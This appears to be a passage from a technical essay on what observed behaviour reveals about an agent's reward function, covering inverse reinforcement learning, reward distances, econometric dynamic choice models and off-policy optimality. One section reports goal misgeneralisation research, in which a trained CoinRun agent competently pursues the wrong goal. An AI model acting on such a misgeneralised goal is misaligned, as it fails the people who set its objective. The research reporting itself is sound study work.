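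A Boltzmann-rational agent takes every action with positive probability, so it eventually visits every state it can reach. Its trajectories therefore give as much information about its reward function as its policy does, except about the rewards for transitions that no trajectory can include.

The better the agent is at pursuing its goal, the longer an observer has to wait for the mistake that reveals what it would do in s₁. If β is 2 instead of 1, the agent leaves s₀ about once in 60,000 decisions, and if β is 3, about once in 15 million.

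The inference also depends on the mistakes having the assumed form, and human mistakes rarely fit any simple formula. Skalse and Abate work out which errors in the model are harmless. One is getting β wrong. An observer who assumes β = 1 when it is really 2 infers advantages twice as large as they should be, but the ranking of policies stays the same. An observer who only needs the optimal policies can use a less accurate model, as long as the agent takes every action with positive probability and takes the best actions most often.

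Assuming the agent is perfectly optimal is much riskier. Skalse and Abate show that this assumption is not robust to any kind of error. If an agent in s₀ leaves by mistake even once, an observer who believes it never errs has to conclude that leaving is exactly as good as staying.

Even the weaker requirement can fail for a systematic reason. Another standard model, maximal causal entropy, describes an agent that maximises its reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. Suppose the agent can end the process for a reward of 5, or move on for no reward to a state with two final actions that each give a reward of 5.5. With γ = 0.9, moving on is worth 4.95 in reward, so ending the process is better. But with β = 1, choosing evenly between two actions adds a bonus of about 0.69. If the agent counts bonuses only until the process ends, moving on is then worth 0.9 × 6.19 ≈ 5.57, and the agent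 moves on about 64% of the time. An observer who assumed the agent was Boltzmann-rational would wrongly infer that moving on is better than ending the process. An observer who used the right model would learn the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution, just as with a Boltzmann-rational agent.

All these results assume exponential discounting, where a reward t steps away has weight γᵗ. But there is much evidence that people discount hyperbolically, with weights like 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At the outset, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. After the person buys the membership, the rest of the plan is worth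 −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. It is unclear what "optimal" should mean for such agents, so Skalse and Abate define three versions of Boltzmann rationality that handle the conflict differently. They find that behaviour generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward function to identify even the correct optimal policy.

### Preferences over lotteries of trajectories

An observer who could ask an agent to compare trajectories wouldn't need to wait for it to make mistakes. Suppose the agent ranks all lotteries over trajectories by their expected discounted reward. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this ranking determines the discounted sums up to a positive affine transformation. Skalse and colleagues show that it therefore determines the rewards up to multiplication by a positive number, changes to unreachable transitions, and potential shaping in which Φ has the same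 value at every starting state. Φ must have the same value at these states because potential shaping subtracts Φ of the starting state from each trajectory's sum. If trajectories from different starting states lost different amounts, their order could change.

Under (5, 1) with r = 0, the agent prefers leaving and taking x to leaving and taking y, and under (1, 5) it prefers the reverse. A single question about this preference is enough to distinguish the two utility functions.

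Choices between lotteries over trajectories can also reveal redistribution, which the agent's behaviour in the environment never shows. In the earlier example, one reward function gave 0 for leaving s₀ wherever the agent arrived, and the other gave 1 for arriving in s₁ and −4 for arriving in the third state. An experimenter could offer a lottery that guarantees the trajectory through s₁, which has a different total reward under each function. No policy can produce this lottery, because an agent that leaves s₀ always has a 20% chance of reaching the third state.

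Mistakes in comparing behaviour also reveal information about rewards. Suppose a judge compares short pieces of behaviour and makes Boltzmann-type errors with β = 1. If the judge prefers a certain transition to no transition 73% of the time, that transition's reward is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Skalse and colleagues show that such comparisons fix the reward of every possible transition exactly, whereas a judge who never errs reveals only which pieces are better. They stress that this result relies heavily on the precise form of the errors and on unlimited data.

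### When two reward functions rank all policies alike

The ranking of all policies by expected discounted reward determines more about the reward function than the optimal policies do, but less than the full ranking of lotteries. This ranking matters in practice because many learning methods improve a policy without finding the best one. Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions give the same ranking of all policies if and only if potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number can turn one into the other.

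Comparing policies by their scores leaves more of the utility function undetermined than comparing lotteries over trajectories does. Redistributing reward among possible successor states, while keeping the expected reward the same, doesn't change any policy's score because policies can't choose which successor they get. The potential Φ can also differ between starting states. Potential shaping lowers every policy's score by the average of Φ over starting states, which is the same for all policies because they can't choose where they start.

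The changes to a utility function that preserve its ranking of policies are almost the same as those that preserve a Boltzmann-rational policy. Both include potential shaping and redistribution, but positive rescaling preserves only the ranking. An observer who watches a Boltzmann-rational agent for long enough can therefore work out how all policies rank in that environment, including policies nothing like the agent's own, but generally can't do so by watching a perfectly optimal agent.

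### A distance between reward functions

An inferred reward function will seldom match the true one exactly, so it helps to know how far off it is. Comparing the two functions reward by reward doesn't show this, because the size of the differences doesn't determine how similarly the functions rank policies. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 changes the values greatly but leaves the ranking the same. If the rewards are tiny, flipping their signs reverses the ranking even though the values barely change.

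*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) solves this by standardising both functions before comparing them. STARC, short for "standardised reward comparison", is a family of distances, each computed in three steps.

The first step, canonicalisation, replaces each reward function with a fixed representative of all those that differ from it by potential shaping and redistribution. One method is to choose any policy π, compute its value function V under the given rewards, and set

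c(R)(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).

Averaging over successors removes redistribution. V removes potential shaping, because a potential that changes the rewards changes V by an equal and opposite amount. The second step, normalisation, divides the result by its length, so multiplying all rewards by a positive number makes no difference. The third step measures the distance between the two results. The procedure follows the same pattern as the proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result above.

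In the example, suppose π stays in s₀ and takes x in s₁. Under (5, 1) with r = 0, V is 10 at s₀ and 5 at s₁. Canonicalisation gives 0 for staying, 0 + 4.5 − 10 = −5.5 for leaving, 0 for x and 1 − 5 = −4 for y. The shaped version with r = −13.5 and (20, 16) gives the same numbers, so its distance from (5, 1) is zero. Under (1, 5), leaving gets −9.1 and y gets 4. Dividing each set of values by its length (6.80 for (5, 1) and 9.94 for (1, 5)) gives entries for leaving and y of about (−0.81, −0.59) and (−0.92, 0.40). These are about 1.00 apart, which becomes 0.50 when halved to make the largest possible distance 1.

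A STARC distance depends on the choices made in defining it, such as which policy to use for π. But in any given environment, any two STARC distances stay within constant factors of each other, so when one is very small, the other is too.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), which also halves the distance, states that almost all pairs of reward functions are close to 0.5 apart. This seems to be a slip. With many states, two unrelated reward functions should be nearly at right angles, and the formula then gives a distance of √2/2, or about 0.71.

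The main reason to use these distances is that they bound regret. Write J₁ and J₂ for the scores that R₁ and R₂ give to a policy, and suppose someone replaces policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that scores at least as well under R₂. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss under R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ K × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d(R₁, R₂),

where d is the distance and K is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. They also prove a bound in the other direction: some replacement of this kind loses at least a smaller constant times the same product. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss, relative to the range of scores that policies can achieve.

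This notion of regret is broader than the earlier one, which considered only policies that are optimal for the wrong function. Under both (5, 1) and (1, 5), staying for ever is the best policy, so an agent that fully optimises either one from s₀ loses nothing. An agent that is still improving its policy can lose, however. It might start with a policy that leaves s₀ with a probability of about 13% at each step and then takes x, and replace it with one that leaves at once and takes y. Under (1, 5), both policies score 4.5. Under (5, 1), the score drops from about 6.7 to 0.9, a loss of 5.8 on a scale with a total range of 9.1. The distance of 0.50 reflects losses like this.

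Skalse and colleagues generated random MDPs with 32 states and four actions and compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions to test how closely various distances correlated with the regret of optimal policies. A STARC distance of the kind computed above had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 and 0.782 for two earlier distances, EPIC and DARD, which don't correct for redistribution.

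The distance between reward functions is harder to measure in larger environments, because it has to be estimated from samples. In a simulated reaching task, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward function with a version that differed only by potential shaping. The true distance is zero, but they estimated about 0.9 on a scale that runs to 2, probably because the estimate adds up absolute differences, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The estimates still put the alternatives in the expected order, from the shaped version to the exact negative of the reward function at 1.7.

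## Predicting choices when the environment changes

The results about reward functions in the last section hold for one environment with fixed transition probabilities. Someone who infers a reward function often wants to use it elsewhere, for instance to predict how a firm will respond to a new law. Two reward functions that rank all policies in the same order in one environment can make different actions optimal in another.

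Suppose two agents can each take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky action that wins or loses with equal chance. The first agent gets 4 for a win and 0 for a loss. The second gets 0 for a win and 4 for a loss, perhaps because it has bet against itself. The risky action has an average reward of 2 for both agents, so both take it. If wins become 90% likely, the average becomes 3.6 for the first agent and 0.4 for the second, so the second switches to the safe action. The two reward functions differ only by successor-state redistribution, which keeps each action's average reward the same, but in this example the averages match only when wins and losses are equally likely.

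### An unlimited range of predictions

Skalse and colleagues generalise this example in their Theorem 4.2. Let R₁ be the true reward function, P₁ the transition probabilities where the observer collects data, and P₂ the transition probabilities in the new environment. Pick any number L(s, a) for each state and action. Then there is a reward function R₂, produced from R₁ by redistribution under P₁, such that

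Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = L(s, a)

for every state and action whose transition probabilities differ between the two environments. Behaviour in the old environment can't distinguish R₂ from R₁, yet in the new one R₂ can give these actions any expected rewards at all.

In the example, let w be the reward for a win and l the reward for a loss. The risky action is worth 2 at even odds whenever w + l = 4. If the chance of a win is 90% instead, the action is worth 0.9w + 0.1(4 − w) = 0.8w + 0.4, which can be any number, depending on w. For example, it is worth −100 when w = −125.5 and l = 129.5. The same method works for any action with two different probability distributions over its successors, because each distribution puts a separate linear condition on the rewards and both conditions can hold at once.

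The theorem holds for even a tiny change in the odds, but the rewards then have to be large. If the chance of a win rises only from 50% to 51%, the risky action is worth 0.02w + 1.96, which is zero only when w = −98 and l = 102. An observer who knew that both rewards were between 0 and 4 could conclude that the action was worth between 1.96 and 2.04 at the new odds, and would correctly predict that the agent still takes it. If the chance rose to 90%, the same observer could only conclude that the action was worth between 0.4 and 3.6, a range that includes values above and below the safe payment.

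Skalse and colleagues conclude that data from optimal or Boltzmann-rational behaviour, among many other sources, are too ambiguous to guarantee that an inferred reward function will work in a different environment. They note that this conclusion relies on rewards that depend on the successor state. An observer who knows that the reward depends only on the state and the action can rule out such rewards, so the risky action has a reward of 2 whatever the odds.

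Potential shaping remains a problem even with that knowledge. Shaping is harmless under any transition probabilities if its term γΦ(s′) can depend on the actual successor s′. When rewards can't depend on s′, the shaped reward has to use the average of γΦ(s′) under the old probabilities instead. If the probabilities change, this average is wrong, and the shaped and unshaped rewards can lead to different choices.

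### Dynamic discrete choice

Economists usually work with rewards that depend only on the state and the action. Their models of repeated choices among a few actions, by people or firms that look ahead, are called dynamic discrete choice models. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write the payoff of action a in state x as

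πₐ(x) + εₐ,

where εₐ is a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. The shocks are drawn afresh each period and can be arbitrarily large, so every action is sometimes the best one. If they follow a standard distribution called the type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities are the same as in the maximal causal entropy model with β = 1, and they again reveal the differences between the actions' values.

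Rust showed in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002, that choices don't determine the payoffs in such models, even if the observer knows the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks. The reason is a matter of counting. With A actions and X states there are AX unknown payoffs. The probabilities in each state sum to one, so the observer has only (A − 1)X independent numbers, which leaves X payoffs free. Kalouptsidi and colleagues express this freedom by choosing a reference action J and writing the payoffs of any other action as

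πₐ = (I − γFₐ)(I − γF_J)⁻¹ π_J + bₐ.

Here πₐ and π_J list the payoffs of the two actions in every state, I is the identity matrix, and Fₐ and F_J are the matrices of transition probabilities. The observer can calculate bₐ from the choice probabilities, the transition probabilities and γ. Any payoffs for J will fit the data if the payoffs for the other actions are calculated from this equation.

### A firm that may leave its market

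In each period, a firm in a market either operates and earns a profit or leaves and collects an exit payment. A firm outside the market either stays out and earns nothing or pays an entry cost and starts to earn in the next period. If the exit payment rises by k, the profit by (1 − γ)k and the entry cost by γk, the firm's choices stay the same. A firm that leaves gets k more. A firm that operates also gains k, because it earns (1 − γ)k more now and its position next period is worth k more, which adds γk after discounting. A firm that enters pays γk more now and recovers that amount from its better position next period.

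The table shows three firms that differ in this way. When it leaves, the resale firm can sell its site for 20, the walk-away firm gets nothing, and the clean-up firm pays 10. The last three columns give the value of operating minus the value of leaving, assuming the firm chooses optimally afterwards. They omit the random shocks to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Firm | Exit payment | Profit | Entry cost | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.9, with a 10% risk of closure | γ = 0.8 |
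|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resale | 20 | 3 | 17 | 1 | −1.2 | −1 |
| Walk-away | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean-up | −10 | 0 | −10 | 1 | 2.6 | 2 |

A negative entry cost is a payment for entering, such as a start-up grant. With γ = 0.9, all three firms enter when they are out and operate when they are in, and each prefers operating to leaving by 1. If shocks were added, an observer who knew the choice probabilities could work out that the profit is 1 plus a tenth of the exit payment and that the entry cost is nine-tenths of the exit payment minus 1, but the exit payment itself could have any value.

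Suppose a new law creates a 10% risk each period that the authorities close an operating firm, which then starts the next period outside the market with no exit payment. The resale firm now prefers to leave while it can still sell its site. The clean-up firm has more reason to operate, because a forced closure would save it the cost of closing. The walk-away firm doesn't react, because it earns 1 for being active whether or not it was active before. If we added small random shocks, the law would make the resale firm leave more often and the clean-up firm leave less often, so an observer who assumed the wrong exit payment could predict the wrong direction for the effect.

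Changing the discount factor also leads the firms to make different choices. At γ = 0.8, the resale firm sells its site and stays out for good, while the other two carry on.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) analyse this ambiguity in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*. In their main model an entrant starts earning immediately, so the entry cost must rise by the full k to offset the other two changes. One of their examples is a hotel chain deciding whether to operate in a small town. Its entry cost includes land, furniture and a building permit, its fixed cost includes property taxes and maintenance, and its exit payment is what it recovers by selling up, minus closing costs. Data on when hotels open and close can't separate these three amounts. Most applied researchers deal with this by setting the exit payment to zero, and some set the fixed cost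 to zero instead. They often call this a normalisation, as if it were as harmless as choosing the zero point of a utility scale.

### Which predictions survive

Utility functions that produce the same behaviour also predict the same response to some changes. Suppose the government offers a grant of 8.5 to every firm that enters. All three firms then do best by leaving and re-entering every other period to collect the grant again. They react alike because the grant adds the same known amount to each firm's payoffs, so the differences between those payoffs stay the same and still cancel out. Kalouptsidi and colleagues credit several earlier papers, including those by Aguirregabiria and Suzuki and by Norets and Tang (2014), with showing that choices determine the response to any known additive change in payoffs. The same papers show that choices generally don't determine the response to changed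 transition probabilities.

A government might instead offer to pay half of the entry cost. For the resale firm this is again worth 8.5, and it starts entering and leaving repeatedly. But the walk-away firm's entry cost is negative, so halving it moves it from −1 to −0.5 and makes the firm slightly less keen to enter. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find the same problem in a simulated market. If the researcher sets the exit payment to zero, the estimated entry costs have to be low or even negative to explain why firms enter, and the predicted effect of a proportional subsidy can have the wrong sign. If the researcher sets fixed costs to zero, estimated profits are too high, and so are the entry costs and exit payments needed to match the observed choices. The predicted increase in entry and exit from the subsidy is then too large.

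Kalouptsidi and colleagues also show that an observer can use agents' choices to predict how they would behave if an action were withdrawn, as long as the withdrawal doesn't also change the possible states in certain ways. An agent with random shocks sometimes takes every action, so the observer already knows how the remaining ones compare. In the tree in the first section, the observer couldn't predict whether the agent would take B or C after A was withdrawn, because the agent had never chosen between them. However, choices generally don't determine how one group would behave with another group's payoffs, for instance if firms in one city had the entry costs of firms in another.

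In a 2013 study, Scott modelled how owners of American fields decide whether to plant crops, given that switching between uses is costly. He set some of the switching costs to zero because nothing in the literature suggested better values. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on land prices, which they treated as a measure of the value of owning a field, and rejected those zeros. The model predicts the same long-run response of land use to crop returns with either set of switching costs. But the two sets lead to opposite predictions about how land use would respond if replanting became more expensive, as it would under a fertiliser tax.

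Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's main example of a failed prediction is the effect of a change in how land prices move over time. Land prices affect entry costs, fixed costs and exit payments, so a firm's response depends on how its costs are divided among the three. In numerical examples, they find that a wrong normalisation can reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that most published predictions about a change in the volatility or long-run average of market conditions follow from the data if the researchers' assumed payoff formulas are right. Predictions also depend on the assumed distribution of the shocks. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, point out that researchers use this distribution first to infer payoffs from choices and then to make predictions from those payoffs. Economic theory rarely suggests which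 distribution is right, so Christensen and Connault propose computing the smallest and largest predictions over all distributions within a chosen distance of the assumed one.

### Bounds on what the data leave open

Even when an agent's choices determine how it would behave after a change, they may not determine how much it would gain from the change. All three firms were always in the market before the grant of 8.5, and with the grant they all spend half their time there. The grant raises a firm's average value over the states it passes through in the long run from 30 to 57.5 for the resale firm, from 10 to 47.5 for the walk-away firm and from 0 to 42.5 for the clean-up firm. In general, the gain is 37.5 minus half the exit payment.

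An observer who can't determine the exit payment may still be able to put bounds on it. Suppose entry costs can't be negative and no buyer would pay more than 20 for the site. Since the entry cost is 1 less than nine-tenths of the exit payment, the exit payment must be between about 1.1 and 20. The grant therefore raises the firm's average value by between 27.5 and 36.9, so the firm gains whichever payoffs are the true ones.

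In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues develop this approach because they find that choices determine only a narrow set of predictions exactly. In *Inference on Linear Programs via Feasibility Testing*, Budanova and Mbakop (2026) apply it to a firm that faces good and bad market conditions. They allow fixed costs and exit payments to vary with those conditions, and restrict them only by assumptions about signs and shapes. When a subsidy pays a fixed sum, the data determine the choice probabilities under the subsidy, so the change in average firm value is a linear function of the unknown payoffs. Linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear function subject to linear inequalities, give the largest and smallest possible values of this change. The inequalities have to be estimated, so Budanova and Mbakop construct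 confidence intervals for these two values. If the whole interval for the smallest value is above zero, the researcher can conclude that the policy raises average firm value under all the payoffs that fit the data and the assumptions.

The discount factor is also unknown, and choice probabilities alone can't determine it. The walk-away firm, for example, prefers operating to leaving by 1 whether γ is 0.9 or 0.8. Most researchers assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) shows that general assumptions about the shape of payoffs can narrow the range of possible values. One such assumption is that farmers earn more from a crop when its market is more profitable. Given the observed choices, a candidate discount factor implies certain payoffs, and the researcher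 can reject it if those payoffs violate the assumption.

Hao and colleagues apply this method to crop choices in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. Among farmers who plant corn after corn about 40% of the time, the discount factors consistent with the assumption range from 0.681 to 0.848. The whole range lies below the values researchers usually assume, which matters for predictions about policies with delayed effects. The method can also work when the exit payment is unknown, and sometimes determines the discount factor even though the payoffs remain ambiguous.

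### Why games are harder

When several firms compete, the payoff of an action also depends on what rivals do at the same time. Suppose firm A earns 6 from entering a market if its rival stays out and −2 if the rival also enters, while firm B earns 2 from entering either way. If the rival enters half the time, entering is worth 2 on average to both firms. If the rival starts to enter 90% of the time, entering is worth −1.2 on average to firm A and still 2 to firm B. Entering is like the earlier risky action for firm A, except that the odds now depend on another player's policy.

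Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, show that this ambiguity comes on top of the freedom to shift payoffs between states. Observing the firm under different transition probabilities can remove the freedom to shift payoffs, but it can't show how payoffs depend on the rival. Observing it against rivals with different policies can do that, but it doesn't remove the freedom to shift payoffs if nothing restricts how they depend on the rival's action. With M states and B possible combinations of rivals' actions, the observer then needs at least two sets of transition probabilities and at least

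(MB − 1)/(M − 1)

rival policies, rounded up to a whole number. With two states and one rival that either enters or stays out, this makes three policies. Fewer are enough if the observer can assume, for instance, that only the number of active rivals matters.

These counts show only whether unlimited data would determine the payoffs, up to a constant. A rival that enters with probabilities of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 in three periods technically provides three policies, but they are so similar that they are nearly useless. Liu and Lin show that if the differences between rival policies are ten times smaller, an observer needs about 100 times as much data to measure the effect of a single rival's action, and about 10,000 times as much to measure an effect that depends on two rivals acting together.

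In data on American Airlines and Southwest, Southwest's behaviour hardly varied. It was active in 95.4% of the 2,204 cases, each of which is one route in one quarter. Even the best-measured effect of Southwest's behaviour has a range of plausible values 52.7 units wide, while the airline's observed choices span only 8.9 units on the same scale. Narrowing the range to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information.

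Knowing every payoff might not be enough to predict what players will choose, because a game can have more than one equilibrium. Suppose two firms would each earn 2 alone in a market and lose 1 if both entered. In one equilibrium only the first firm enters, in another only the second does, and in a third both randomise. A new policy could lead to any of them. Kline and Tamer (2024), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games*, therefore predict a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The set allows for every equilibrium and all payoffs that fit the data. Their method covers changes in payoffs and in the number of players, and they apply it to airlines' decisions about which markets to serve.

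The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) adds the problem of hidden factors that affect several players at once. If firms crowd into the same towns because of a local advantage the researcher can't see, competition will look less damaging than it is.

### Learning from several environments

Changes in the environment cause these errors, but they also provide evidence about the agent's rewards. Suppose the agent with the risky action is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. At even odds, it takes the risky action about 73% of the time, whether it gets 4 only for a win or only for a loss. When wins become 90% likely, it takes the risky action about 93% of the time in the first case and 35% in the second. The frequency at even odds implies that w + l = 4, and the frequency at the new odds gives the value of 0.9w + 0.1l, so together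 they determine both rewards. A perfectly optimal agent's choices would provide less evidence. If it switched to the safe action, an observer who already knew that w + l = 4 could infer only that 0.8w + 0.4 is at most 1, so w is at most 0.75.

An observer who watched the three firms before and after the grant of 8.5 would learn nothing about the exit payment, because all three respond to the grant in the same way. The predictions that can safely be made from old data are exactly the ones that provide no new information when they come true. Watching how the firms respond to the risk of closure would reveal the exit payment, because each responds differently.

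Amin and Singh (2016) studied an observer who can choose the agent's environments. They showed that if the observer can set any transition probabilities, a few experiments are enough to recover the reward function as fully as is possible in principle. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) considered agents that follow the maximal causal entropy model, with rewards that depend only on the state and action. They proved that observing such an agent in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors in the same environment, determines its rewards up to a constant.

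All of this requires the agent's payoffs to stay the same while its environment changes. Liu and Lin state this assumption explicitly and warn that differences between markets or years don't automatically count as useful variation. A hotel chain may behave differently in two towns because its costs differ, in which case the two sets of choices are evidence about two different payoff functions.

### Goal misgeneralisation

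The same ambiguity arises in machine learning, even when researchers write the reward function themselves. The trained agent may behave as if it had a different reward function that happened to agree with theirs throughout training. If the agent then competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

The best-known example comes from a 2022 paper by Langosco and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right end, so the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end would have produced the same behaviour. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to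 the end of the level. When they placed the coin at random in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

Those extra levels serve the same purpose as the second environment in the examples above, because they give more reward to an agent that seeks the coin than to one that only heads right. Without them, the training rewards did not favour either goal. Skalse and colleagues similarly argue that if a reward function is inferred in one environment and used in another with very different states, the result depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning its built-in tendency to favour some explanations over others that fit equally well.

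## Optimality at histories the policy never reaches

In CoinRun, an agent could earn the highest possible reward in training regardless of what it would have done if the coin had been elsewhere. Similarly, a policy can maximise expected utility regardless of what it prescribes at histories it never reaches. A stricter standard requires the policy to be optimal at those histories too.

Write V(π) for the expected utility of a policy π before anything happens, and V(π | h) for its expected utility from history h onwards. A policy π is optimal in advance if

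V(π) ≥ V(σ) for every policy σ.

It is optimal at every history if

V(π | h) ≥ V(σ | h) for every policy σ and every history h.

A policy that is optimal at every history is also optimal in advance, because the starting point is itself a history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give both conditions for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and maximises its expected reward. They define the optimal policy by its total expected reward, then state which action it must take at each history. They concede in a footnote that the agent may technically ignore the second condition "off-policy", meaning at histories that its own policy rules out.

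### What optimality in advance implies

The footnote relies on a short lemma, which assumes that the tree is finite and that the outcome depends only on the actions the agent takes and on chance.

*If π is optimal in advance, its continuation is best from every history it reaches. At the histories it doesn't reach, π can prescribe anything at all and still be optimal in advance.*

To prove this, note that the probability of reaching h under π is a product:

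P(h) = π(a₁) × P(o₁ | a₁) × π(a₂ | a₁o₁) × P(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) × …

Each factor is the probability of an action or an observation that comes before h, so P(h) doesn't depend on what the policy prescribes at h or later. Let σ be a policy that agrees with π except at h and the histories that continue it. Both policies reach h with the same probability, and they lead to the same outcomes whenever they miss h. Therefore

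V(σ) − V(π) = P(h) × [V(σ | h) − V(π | h)].

If P(h) is positive and σ has the better continuation, then V(σ) is higher than V(π), so π was not optimal in advance. If P(h) is zero, V(σ) equals V(π) whatever σ prescribes from h onwards. The same holds if σ differs from π at many unreached histories, because the two policies still agree at every history they reach.

The policy "take A, and take C if ever at the second point" is therefore optimal in advance for U in the original tree. Replacing C with B would improve the continuation by 6, but the policy reaches the second point with probability 0, so the change adds 0 × 6 = 0 to expected utility.

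The equation also applies to histories that are rare but reachable. If a policy's expected utility is within δ of the best possible, its continuation at h is within δ/P(h) of the best. If h has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring, a policy whose expected utility is 0.001 below the best could have a continuation at h that is as much as 1,000 below the best. Approximate optimality therefore constrains an agent's choices at very rare histories almost as little as at histories it never reaches.

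### What the stronger standard demands

A policy that is optimal at every history has to get many more choices right than one that is only optimal in advance. Suppose an agent picks one of two actions at each step and then sees one of two observations. Each step can go four ways, so there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 histories of length ten. A deterministic policy fixes the actions, so it reaches at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them, fewer than one in a thousand. Over the ten steps, a complete policy prescribes an action at 349,525 histories, but optimality in advance constrains at most 1,023 of these choices.

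In an MDP the list is shorter, because the policy can go by the state alone. Optimality at every history then means that the policy's value function satisfies the Bellman optimality equation at every state:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

In the earlier example of staying in s₀ or leaving for s₁, with r = 0 and (x, y) = (5, 1), suppose the policy stays in s₀ and would take y in s₁. Its value function is 10 at s₀ and 1 at s₁. The equation holds at s₀, since staying is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 and leaving appears to be worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. It fails at s₁, where the best action is worth 5.

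Checking the equation only at the states the policy visits isn't enough to show that the policy is optimal. If (x, y) is (20, 1) instead, the same policy has the same value function, and the equation still holds at s₀. But leaving and taking x is worth 18, so the policy isn't even optimal in advance. To discover this, the agent has to consider what it could do in s₁, which it never visits, though it may only need to know whether anything there is worth enough to justify leaving. So even the weaker standard, optimality in advance, requires some thought about unreached states, although it doesn't require the policy to prescribe the best action in them.

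In a finite tree, an agent can always meet the stronger standard without losing expected utility by working backwards from the last choices. This can be harder in infinite problems. Shreve and Bertsekas (1978), in *Alternative Theoretical Frameworks for Finite Horizon Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimal Control*, discuss systems with a continuum of states, where a policy must be a mathematically well-behaved function for its expected cost to exist. The class of policies that theorists usually allowed contains one that is nearly optimal from almost every starting state, given a probability distribution over those states, but it may not contain one that is nearly optimal from every starting state. They prove that, under mild conditions on the costs, a somewhat larger class always contains such a policy.

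### Beliefs after events with probability zero

To choose well at an unreached history, an agent needs beliefs about its situation there. Whether it has them depends on why the history has probability zero.

Suppose a hidden switch determines what B and C are worth. If the switch is up, which has a probability of 0.7, B is worth 6 and C is worth 0. If it is down, the values are the other way round. A is worth 10 in both cases. When the agent moves on to the second point, a lamp lights up green or red, and green has a probability of 0.9 if the switch is up and 0.2 if it is down. The agent's policy is to take A, so it never sees the lamp. It can still work out what green would mean:

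P(up | moved on, green) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 0.91.

At that history, B is worth about 5.5 and C about 0.5, so the agent should take B. The probability that the agent moves on doesn't enter the calculation, because its model gives the probability of each observation after any actions but doesn't assign probabilities to the actions themselves. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls AIXI a "decoupled Bayesian agent" because it has prior beliefs only about its environment and treats its choice of policy as independent of that environment.

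Game theorists take a similar approach. In *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (2025), a player's beliefs at each history are conditional on the other players using strategies that allow play to reach that history, not on the player's own strategy.

Now suppose the lamp lights up blue, although the agent's model gave blue a probability of zero whichever way the switch was set. Bayes' rule then requires dividing zero by zero. No change of policy would avoid this, because the model rules out blue after every action. The agent still has to choose between B and C, but without any belief about how the switch is set.

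An agent that also assigns probabilities to its own actions can run into this problem even if nothing unexpected happens in its environment. If it is certain that it will take A, then "I move on" has probability zero, so conditioning on it also means dividing zero by zero.

### Trembles

One way to obtain the missing beliefs is to assume that nothing has a probability of exactly zero. Suppose an agent with U intends to take A but moves on by mistake with probability ε. Its expected utility is 10(1 − ε) + 6ε if it would take B at the second point and 10(1 − ε) if it would take C, so choosing B gains 6ε. When ε is 0.001, the gain is only 0.006, but it is positive for any ε above zero.

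If every action has some chance of occurring by mistake (a "tremble"), and the model gives every observation a positive probability, the agent can reach every history. By the lemma, a policy that is optimal in advance must then choose the best continuation at every history. But large trembles can change which action is best. If B were worth 10.1, the agent should move on. With a 5% chance of taking C by mistake at the second point, however, moving on would be worth only about 9.6, and the agent should not do it. Theorists therefore let the trembles shrink towards zero.

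The method assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the facts it is uncertain about. Suppose instead that the agent with the lamp slips 1% of the time when the switch is up and 3% of the time when it is down. A slip is then evidence that the switch is down, and the probability of "up" after a slip and a green light is 0.78 rather than 0.91. The agent's slips also cannot explain a blue light. The lamp must slip too, and the agent's belief then depends on how likely blue is in each switch position. If blue is equally unlikely in both, the agent's belief that the switch is up stays at 0.7. If blue has probability ε when the switch is up and ε² when it is down, that belief approaches 1 as ε shrinks. If the two probabilities are swapped, it approaches 0.

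### Conditional and lexicographic probabilities

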